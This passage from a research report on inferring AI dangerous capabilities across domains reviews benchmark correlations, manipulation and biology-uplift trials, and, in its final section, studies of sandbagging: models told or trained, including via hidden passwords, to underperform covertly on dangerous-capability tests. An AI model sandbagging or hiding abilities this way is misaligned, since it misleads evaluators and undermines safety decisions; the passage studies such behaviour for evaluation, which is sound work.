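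Both results can be right. With 96 rows, a group of benchmarks must share a lot of variance for parallel analysis to count it as a separate factor, but a little extra information is enough to improve a prediction. The predictive test is more useful for ratings, because a developer wants to know how far a model's score in an untested domain might be from the expected one. The 77% figure is probably too favourable for an untested domain, because when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. Hiding all four would have been closer to sideways transfer, but Zhu did not run that test.

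Newer models also tend to be better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date and scale explained 46% of the variance in the economic scores without using other benchmarks. Part of the apparent transfer between domains therefore reflects only how recent a model is. Adjusting for release date lowered the largest factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true drop could be zero.

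### What a correlation says about one model

Suppose evaluators know a model's score on one test and want to predict its score on another. If the correlation between the tests is r, the typical error of the best straight-line prediction is

√(1 − r²)

times the original spread of scores. At r = 0.73 this is 0.68. Knowing the first score has removed only about a third of the uncertainty about the second.

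| Scores compared | Correlation | Error left, as a share of the original spread |
|---|---|---|
| Least related pair of MMLU subjects (Xie and colleagues) | 0.489 | 87% |
| Average for BIG-Bench Hard tasks (Kearns) | 0.64 | 77% |
| Average for twelve tests (Ilić and Gignac) | 0.73 | 68% |
| Average for twelve benchmarks (Zhu) | 0.79 | 61% |
| Median for MMLU subjects (Xie and colleagues) | 0.916 | 40% |

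Kearns and Zhu report correlations between rankings, so their rows are approximate. The correlation would have to be 0.995 to reduce the error to 10% of the original spread.

In an invented example, models average 50% on a biology test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the developer's threshold is 80%. A new model scores two standard deviations above average on a coding test, and the correlation between the tests is 0.73. Its predicted biology score is 72%, which is below the threshold. But the typical error is about 10 points, so its true score could plausibly be between 52% and 92%, and it has about a 21% chance of being over the threshold. A developer who used the predicted score as the rating would give too little protection to about one in five such models.

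On this evidence, results in one domain are good enough to decide which other domains to test first, but they can't replace testing where missing a capability would have serious consequences. Using more benchmarks helps. Predictions from Zhu's average of eleven benchmarks left an error of 47% of the original spread, compared with 68% for a single test at r = 0.73.

All these estimates assume that the new model resembles the ones in the sample. The old correlations may fail for a model trained in an unusual way, for example on far more biology data than competing models.

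### Models with uneven profiles

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a general index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It is related to item response theory and gives each model one capability number. They fitted it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number explained 81% of the variance on average.

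The prediction errors differed by company. Several of Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths. Epoch AI has also described a second component in benchmark scores, after general capability, that combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

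Newer models are also uneven across domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and a software score of 164, while Claude Fable 5.1 has 164 and 167. If a developer set a software threshold at 165 but had only the general scores, Astra would be above the threshold and Fable below it, the reverse of where their software scores place them. These differences are small, and they would not matter for a threshold far from both models' scores. Transfer between domains is least reliable for models close to a threshold, whose ratings are also the hardest to decide.

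Downward transfer can also fail in vision. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of working out the missing piece of a pattern. People find the picture version easier, averaging about 81% on it, compared with 43% to 44% for small groups who tried a version made of text symbols. The models did better on the text version. An evaluator who ranked the two versions by human difficulty would expect a model that does well on the text to do well on the pictures too, and would often be wrong. The models' picture scores also had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on eleven standard benchmarks, though ten models are too few to be conclusive.

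Some of these failures come from the input format. In another test, a search game with hidden tokens, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the picture, although the text contained no new information about the game. A low score on a visual task may therefore be weak evidence of what a model can do once someone describes the scene in words, which a user who wants to cause harm can often do.

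### Time horizons

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model succeeds half the time. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. In visual computer use, where the model operates ordinary programs and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model that succeeded half the time on 100-minute programming tasks would have succeeded half the time on computer-use tasks of one to two and a half minutes.

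The exact ratio is uncertain, partly because METR had only overall scores for some benchmarks and had to assume how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between people would shift METR's software horizons by a factor of 2.3. Even an error of that size in both domains would not close a 40-fold gap. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap, however, since one computer-use benchmark's developers traced 75% of failures to them.

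If difficulty is measured by human working time, downward transfer between these domains would have failed badly in 2025, because models that could do an hour of programming could not be trusted with five minutes of clicking through menus. Sideways transfer would have failed too, since a horizon of 100 minutes in one domain did not mean 100 minutes in another. Rates of progress transferred better than levels of ability. Horizons in computer use were roughly two years behind those in software but were doubling about as fast. Self-driving was an exception, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

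These levels are now out of date. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. Computer use has also advanced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark. That score is not a time horizon, so it does not show how much of the old gap remains.

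The gap between work that a computer can check and work that calls for judgment has also become more prominent. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train models by trial and error on coding and mathematics because software can mark the answers, but they can't easily do the same for choosing a research direction. Success in software is therefore stronger evidence of ability in another domain with checkable answers than in one without them.

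### Differences within a domain

Tasks in the same domain that take people equally long can still differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate described the group as a whole much better than it described most of the individual tasks. Even for two software tasks of similar length, inferring the model's result on one from its result on the other would often have been wrong.

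Upward transfer also depends on where on the scale a developer starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller step for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. A developer could reasonably have assumed that a model able to do the 3-minute tasks could do most of the 30-minute ones, but the asymmetric rule forbids that inference as firmly as the much weaker one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

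The step from benchmarks to real work is harder to judge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at 80% success, the horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The true ratios could be much smaller, because Naam derived the benchmark horizons from Epoch's general index instead of measuring them, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a shortfall more directly by giving six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two with the highest general scores, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The ban on upward transfer is good advice for a developer who wants to claim from benchmark results alone that a model can do a job.

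Epoch's standard for employees is less helpful for dangerous capabilities, where one success in many attempts can be enough. A model could fall well short of that standard and still be over a threshold for cyberattacks.

### Removing hacking from the training data

Developers sometimes try to separate abilities in different domains. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. TNW's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

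The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the ability in place. If we treat the test as a single task on CAISI's scale, the filter lowered the model's rating by about 140 points, while the filtered model was still about 375 points ahead of its predecessor. The model may have kept most of the ability because hacking draws heavily on programming and general reasoning, which the filter did not affect, or because the filter missed some of the material. We cannot tell from the scores which explanation is right.

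On either explanation, a subject's absence from the training data is poor evidence for a rule-out. A developer who had skipped the hacking test because the model had not studied hacking would have been badly mistaken. Sideways transfer from software, where the model's training was intact, would probably have given a better estimate. That estimate would have been somewhat too high, leading to stronger safeguards than necessary.

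An overall score also doesn't show which abilities the model lost. If the filter mainly removed knowledge of rare, advanced techniques, the model may be as capable as before against poorly defended networks but much less capable against well-defended ones. The case for upward transfer would then be weaker than for an unfiltered model with the same score on easy tasks. If the losses were spread evenly, the filter would make little difference to transfer in either direction.

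### Why benchmarks say little about stakes

The studies of benchmark scores compare subjects, formats and levels of difficulty. They do not sort tasks by how much harm a mistake or misuse would cause, and public benchmarks seldom include tasks that differ in this way. A wrong answer to an MMLU question on medicine, for example, does not harm a patient. A correlation between medicine and history scores therefore shows how closely knowledge of the two subjects is related, but not how models perform when the stakes are higher.

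SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. In its 2025 study, METR noted that the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, had no significant correlation with the price of the job. This surprised METR, which had expected expensive jobs to take longer and so be harder. METR still had no explanation in a note from January 2026.

Price is a rough measure of stakes, and this result comes from one model on one benchmark. But if it holds more widely, ranking jobs by price gives no reason to prefer downward transfer to upward transfer. To test whether the same is true of harm, evaluators would need pairs of tasks that require the same skill and differ only in stakes, such as the fraudulent emails to a power station and a flower shop.

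## Human trials of manipulation and laboratory work

Some dangerous capabilities depend on a person as well as a model. A model has manipulated someone only if that person's beliefs or actions change, and its advice on growing a virus is dangerous only if somebody can follow it. Benchmarks usually leave people out, but two large experiments published in 2026 included them. One tested manipulation in several domains, which bears on sideways transfer. The other tested whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory, which bears on upward transfer from written tests to practical work.

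### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries: the UK, the US and India. The paper defines manipulation as persuasion that works by getting around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts.

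Each participant first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read static cards that argued mostly for one side, while the others talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. With explicit steering, DeepMind instructed it to pursue that goal using specific manipulative techniques. With non-explicit steering, DeepMind gave it no instruction to manipulate and told it not to deceive the participant or make up facts. Participants then rated their view again and had two chances to act on it, the second of which cost them money.

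In public policy, one question was whether police should use live facial recognition. Participants could sign a petition and then donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see an adviser and stake a real bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements, and could then ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned at the end.

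DeepMind counted a view as strengthened if it moved at least halfway to the nearer end of the scale. It counted a view as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side the model or the cards favoured.

The results are odds ratios, which compare the model with the cards. In finance, explicit steering strengthened the views of 316 participants but not those of 328 others, while the cards strengthened the views of 99 but not those of 489 others. The odds ratio is (316/328) ÷ (99/489), or 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

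| Outcome | Steering | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View strengthened | Explicit | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| View strengthened | Non-explicit | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| View flipped | Explicit | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| View flipped | Non-explicit | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
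| Petition or adviser | Explicit | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Petition or adviser | Non-explicit | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Money | Explicit | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| Money | Non-explicit | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The model did significantly better than the cards in six of the eight comparisons in public policy, six in finance and only one in health. In another health comparison, it did significantly worse.

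### Why the health results were weak

Gemini 3 Pro seemed hardly better than a set of cards at changing minds about health, so a developer who had tested only health might have badly underestimated its advantage in finance. But the weak health results don't necessarily mean that the model was less persuasive on health.

The cards explain much of the difference. They strengthened the views of 58% of participants in health, 47% in public policy and only 17% in finance. The explicitly steered model strengthened the views of 59%, 56% and 49%, so finance was its worst domain by this measure. In the table it looks strongest in finance because the finance cards were so weak. The health cards were reviews from a supposed focus group, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest participants may have found these more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. A strengthened view also means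 something different in each domain, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

The weak health results may also understate the model's ability to persuade. Participants found it less knowledgeable, less engaging and more repetitive on health, possibly because its safety training makes it cautious about medical topics. If so, the results partly reflect propensity, and someone who removed the caution might get a more persuasive model. The health results are therefore poor evidence for ruling out the capability.

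*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's own summary, concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another. The study tested only one model, so it can't fully establish this. The size of the effect varied between domains, but the models that are best at manipulating people about money might still be the best at manipulating them about health. DeepMind would have to run the experiments with several models to find out, as benchmark studies do when they correlate scores across domains.

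The practical advice to test each domain separately is still sound, because a developer with a single new model needs to know the size of the effect. King also notes that Google DeepMind's safety framework now has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. If one threshold covers all domains, the strongest result should count for more than the average, since someone who wants to manipulate people can choose the domain where the model is most effective.

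### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in only five of twelve. These counts come from the paper's table of tests; its text gives different totals for the UK and the US. In public policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action, although their views strengthened less often.

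These comparisons pool everyone in a country, including the third of participants who only read cards. They therefore measure how readily people changed their views or acted, whatever had persuaded them, and not whether the model was better or worse at manipulating people in India. Indian participants also saw different policies and funds. A developer still has good reason not to apply a British or American result to India, but would need each country's odds ratios to know how large the error might be.

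### How often the model manipulated and how well it worked

DeepMind also used a second language model to count how often the model used eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and blaming an out-group. It did this only in public policy, where it had checked the second model's judgments. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of responses with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering. These rates are approximate because the second model was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones, measured against the opinions of lay people.

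Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulation, yet in public policy it did not make the model significantly more successful on any of the four outcomes. In finance and health it sometimes did, but without counts of manipulative techniques in those domains, we can't tell whether the techniques were the reason.

Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt when a participant was already resisting.

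On this evidence, a model that seldom manipulates may be as good at changing minds as one that manipulates constantly. Developers therefore can't substitute a count of manipulative techniques in transcripts for trials with human participants before a release.

Even the counts depended on the setting. When DeepMind replaced the participants with language models simulating people, the rates rose to 64.5% with explicit steering and 22.3% without it. Simulated conversations are much cheaper than human trials, but here they gave more than twice the rate measured with human participants.

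### What the study shows about the asymmetric rule

Akbulut and colleagues describe all three domains as high-stakes, so moving a result between them is sideways transfer, which the asymmetric rule does not cover. To test downward transfer, they would have needed a low-stakes domain, such as choosing a film. The rule predicts that a model able to sway people about their savings can also sway them about films. That may well be right, but people also hold firm opinions about films, and the study did not test whether a model could change them.

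The study offers only a rough comparison of stakes, between outcomes within the same domain. In finance, the odds ratio with explicit steering was 4.76 for strengthening a view about imaginary money and 1.52 for getting people to stake a real bonus. In public policy, it was 2.10 for flipping a view and 1.25 for a donation. The model's advantage over the cards was smaller when acting on a view involved real money, which fits the ban on upward transfer. The support is weak because stating a view and spending money are different kinds of outcome, and the bonuses were a few dollars at most. King writes that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to study higher stakes, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

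### A trial with 153 novices

In biology, researchers usually ask how much uplift a model provides. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that in safety research the word means an increase in what people can do because they have access to AI. Uplift therefore depends on the model, the person, and what that person could have done with a search engine.

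The largest laboratory trial of uplift took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

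The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI had no statistically significant effect on any single task. The strongest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more participants completed the step with AI than without it.

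Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it.

### The gap between written tests and laboratory work

The same generation of models outperformed experts on written questions about laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the best model answered 43.8% of questions correctly on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments, while virologists answered 22.1% correctly in their own areas of expertise. Participants in the trial could use OpenAI's o3, which beat 94% of virology experts on questions of this kind, according to one of the trial's co-authors writing for METR (2026).

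Novices can also do well on written and computer-based tasks if they have AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave people without biology training eight sets of these tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on several of the tests, although they often did worse than the AI alone. The samples were small, with ten people taking the written tests and 47 doing the programming tasks. Still, 4.16 is well above the laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42 and above the top of its interval.

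Anyone who inferred laboratory uplift from written scores would have overestimated it. Before the results came out, biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The researchers had planned for 18.8% and 40.4%. Leaving the laboratory rating blank, as the asymmetric rule requires, would have avoided this mistake.

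However, so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence for ruling out that the models helped, even for novices using mid-2025 models.

Written tests were more useful when models scored low on them. If a model must know what experts know before it can help in a laboratory, then a model that fails the test can't help. This is the contrapositive of downward transfer. The co-author writing for METR explains that companies relied on this reasoning until recently, treating models that knew less than experts as safe. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so those tests can no longer rule out that a model could help.

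### Where the novices went wrong

A common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn at the bench and rarely write down. Hong and colleagues find some support for it, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and a video can show what healthy cells look like. But more than half of the novices succeeded at cell culture without AI, even though the researchers had expected tacit knowledge to make that task difficult.

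Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, use the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to offer another explanation for the results of the DNA assembly task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which only required reading sequences. The original analysis counted 56 participants in the AI group as choosing correctly. Many of them had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 went into their last attempt with the right pieces and a suitable method. Hands-on skill had looked like the main obstacle because only 12 of the 56 finished the task, but those 12 were 41% of the 29 who had the right pieces and a suitable method.

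Sixty participants in the AI group ordered materials. If all of them had started correctly and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at the laboratory work. But about half of the 60 went wrong at a step that the models should have been good at, and the models often gave incorrect advice. The high written scores did not carry over even to another task that required no laboratory skill.

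Elicitation was also part of the problem. Benchmark questions are precise and written by experts, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a model could have examined photographs of their cells. But participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so more use alone would not have closed the gap.

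### Newer models and contrary evidence

The trial's result may already be out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. Applying the 2025 result to today's models is a risky transfer because it assumes that newer models will fail where older ones did.

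The UK's AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help. The first result is about writing a plan, so a large effect is consistent with the results from other written tasks. The second contradicts the tacit knowledge explanation more directly, but success with AI is uplift only if people without AI do worse.

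Some laboratory work no longer has to be done by hand. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. The assembly worked in all three attempts, a better success rate than in simulation. This is probably because the researchers kept returning error messages in the real runs until the model had fixed its mistakes, while in simulation it did not always check its own work. Three attempts are very few, but they show how an upward transfer that fails when a novice does the pipetting might succeed when the same model instructs a robot.

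Models still struggle with some practical decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. When given a one-sentence hint, the models showed that they had the relevant knowledge, so they had mainly failed to recognize that it applied. The same model may therefore be much more useful to an expert, who could supply such hints, than to a novice, who could not.

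Developers have started to test practical work more directly. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because charts chosen for scientific papers may be tidier than the data researchers see every day. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new test of how much of a simulated laboratory procedure GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. Both are closer to laboratory practice than a quiz is, but neither involves a person doing laboratory work.

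### What a developer can do before the next trial

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against treating inexperience as protection, because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their view some support in cell culture and less elsewhere, since about 94% of participants did not complete the core tasks. Real attackers would face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and joining the separate steps into one process. But they might have more than eight weeks, better tools or some training.

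Trials like this are slow. The one in Cambridge took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author writing for METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what the written tests mean, and using the tests to assess individual models in between. Companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them. Under that arrangement, a high written score would lead the developer to prepare safeguards but, as the asymmetric rule requires, would not count as proof of laboratory uplift.

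The arrangement works only if a developer can tighten the safeguards later. The co-author points out that this is possible for a model that stays on the company's servers, but not for one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a downloadable model has to make the decision before release, and a blank rating provides no basis for it.

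## Models that underperform when a test looks dangerous

A developer who leaves a high-risk rating blank until someone runs the right test assumes that the model will do its best on it. That assumption is weakest for the most important tests, because a model that recognises a dangerous-capability test may have a reason to fail it that it lacks when repairing software or answering history questions. If it then sandbags, it will fail in dangerous settings despite succeeding in harmless ones.

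Because the asymmetric rule forbids upward transfer, an evaluator who follows it would set aside the model's success and have only the failed test as a finding about the high-risk setting. The developer might then treat that failure as ruling out the capability, even though the success was better evidence of what the model can do.

### Why a model might hold back

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, describe the motive mathematically. An imaginary agent goes through a safety test of 50 steps. At each step it chooses one of five actions, and the evaluator scores the result for danger. If the total reaches a limit, the developer withdraws the agent, which loses everything it has earned. If the total stays below the limit, the developer releases the agent, and it can then do as it likes for T′ further steps. Dyer and colleagues assume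 that the agent wants to do dangerous things, so its reward at each step equals its danger score. At any point in the test, its prospects are worth

(expected reward from the rest of the test) + P × T′ × μ,

where P is its chance of getting through the test and μ is the average reward from its most dangerous action.

In the simulations, μ was 78.4 and the strictest limit was 200, so an agent that always chose its most dangerous action would pass the limit at the third step on average. The shortest period after release was 100 steps, worth 7,840 to an agent that reached it. The best strategy was therefore to switch early to the safest action. With a limit of 1,000, the agent chose its most dangerous action for the first five to ten steps and then mixed in safer ones.

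The result depends on an agent that has goals for after its release, knows about the limit and plans around it. We can find out only by experiment whether real language models are like that. But the formula explains why the motive to underperform should be strongest in high-risk tests, since developers do not usually withdraw a model for scoring high on an ordinary programming benchmark.

### Models told to underperform

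The easiest way to study sandbagging is to ask a model to do it, as Van der Weij and colleagues did in 2024 with leading models of the time. Cacioli (2026) recounts in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* that the models could score badly on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their general performance, and that whoever controlled a model could set its scores almost at will. Such a model could therefore be made to score just below a threshold.

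OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The card gives the same two figures for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A score of 68.9% would not look suspicious, because a weaker model could easily get it without underperforming. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if the model tried to underperform covertly.

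A developer can see when a model refuses and can allow for refusals by counting them as successes, but a deliberate wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake.

These experiments are strong evidence that models can sandbag but weak evidence that they would do so unasked, since a model that underperforms on request is following instructions. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) came closer to testing the motive by warning three older models that they would lose some of their abilities if they scored high. A plain warning barely changed their scores, but many scores fell sharply when another model had repeatedly rewritten the warning to be more persuasive. An evaluator who tries one warning and sees no drop has learned little about how the model would react to a more convincing one. Chaudhary also found that on harder questions the models often planned to answer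 wrongly but then gave the right answer.

### The same questions with and without a warning

Evaluators can look for sandbagging by changing only how dangerous a test appears. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Propensities Please* with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 135 ordinary data-analysis tasks. In the plain condition, the model received only the task. In the other, a note presented the same task as part of a dangerous-capability test. According to the note, the model had already given as many correct answers as it was allowed and needed to score low on this question to stay in use.

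The model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, also instructed it to underperform covertly on dangerous-capability tests. The prompt gave the model the goal of helping users and included a warning that developers would modify a model that scored highly on those tests.

Haroen and colleagues looked only at questions the model had answered correctly in the plain condition. They counted an answer as sandbagged if it was wrong and a second model, given the transcript, classified the mistake as deliberate. The model never sandbagged in the plain condition, but it sandbagged on 43% of the questions with the note. After they trained it further on fictional documents that described the test and its consequences as real, it sandbagged on 96% of the questions with the note and still on none without it.

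The model's written reasoning explains most of the increase. Before the extra training, the reasoning expressed doubt about the note in about half of attempts, and the model nearly always answered those questions honestly. The reasoning accepted the note in 42% of attempts, and the model sandbagged in almost all of them. The 43% figure therefore mostly measures how often the model accepted the note. An evaluator who relied on the note alone would have seen less than half of the sandbagging that occurred once the model took the test seriously.

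Because Kimi K2.6 had instructions to score low, these figures don't measure how often it would sandbag without them. The method is still useful for models without such instructions. If a model's score falls when only the label changes, lack of ability cannot explain the fall. The model might have become more cautious instead of sandbagging, but either way the lower score understates what it can do. An unchanged score is weaker evidence, because the model may not have believed the label. The method can show that a dangerous label changes a model's answers, but it can't measure how much the model knows about weapons, because the questions are harmless.

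### Scores below chance

Psychologists can catch some people who fake mental impairments by looking for test scores worse than chance. Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each. Someone who knows nothing should get about 50 right by guessing, and has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of getting 30 or fewer. A person who scores 30 has almost certainly recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

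In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small language models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question, so guessing would give 10%. No model scored significantly below chance in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. The third, Llama-3-8B, followed it by favouring options in the middle of the list, whether or not they were correct. When Cacioli instead told the models to choose the least likely answer, the first two scored as low as 2.4%, so they could recognise and avoid right answers even though the instruction to underperform had not made them do it.

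In a follow-up, Cacioli rotated the answer options. When told to underperform, Llama-3-8B chose option E about half the time, whether or not the options were rotated. With the options rotated, it was right on 72.1% of questions whose correct answer was E and on only 4.3% of those whose correct answer was A. Its accuracy when answering honestly was 38.0%. An evaluator could notice such a lopsided pattern without knowing how capable the model is. But only one of the three models showed it clearly, and a more capable model could use a subtler strategy.

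A score below chance is good evidence of sandbagging, but a score above chance is hardly any evidence against it. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.9%, far above chance, so checking for below-chance scores would have missed its sandbagging.

### Models trained to underperform

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. Some of the models had learned during training to sandbag, so the blue team could not find the cause by looking for an instruction in the prompt.

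Two of the five models were sandbagging. The red team had trained each of them to imitate a much smaller model unless a hidden password appeared in the prompt. The password let the red team prove that the models still had the ability. One model, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of test, while the other, Oak, did so only on hacking challenges. Oak's password was a small change in the indentation of its tool descriptions.

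The other three models were honest, but the red team had made them look suspicious. One overused double negatives, and another switched languages while reasoning. The third was a small model that the red team had padded to look like a large one, so its poor results seemed surprising.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. It classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models, and it was confident that Cedar was the only one a developer should deploy. It then had 80 more hours in which it could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. It caught Cedar this time but became less suspicious of Oak. The methods differed widely in how well they worked:

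| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar, whose mistakes resembled those of a real weaker model, and raised false alarms about honest models |
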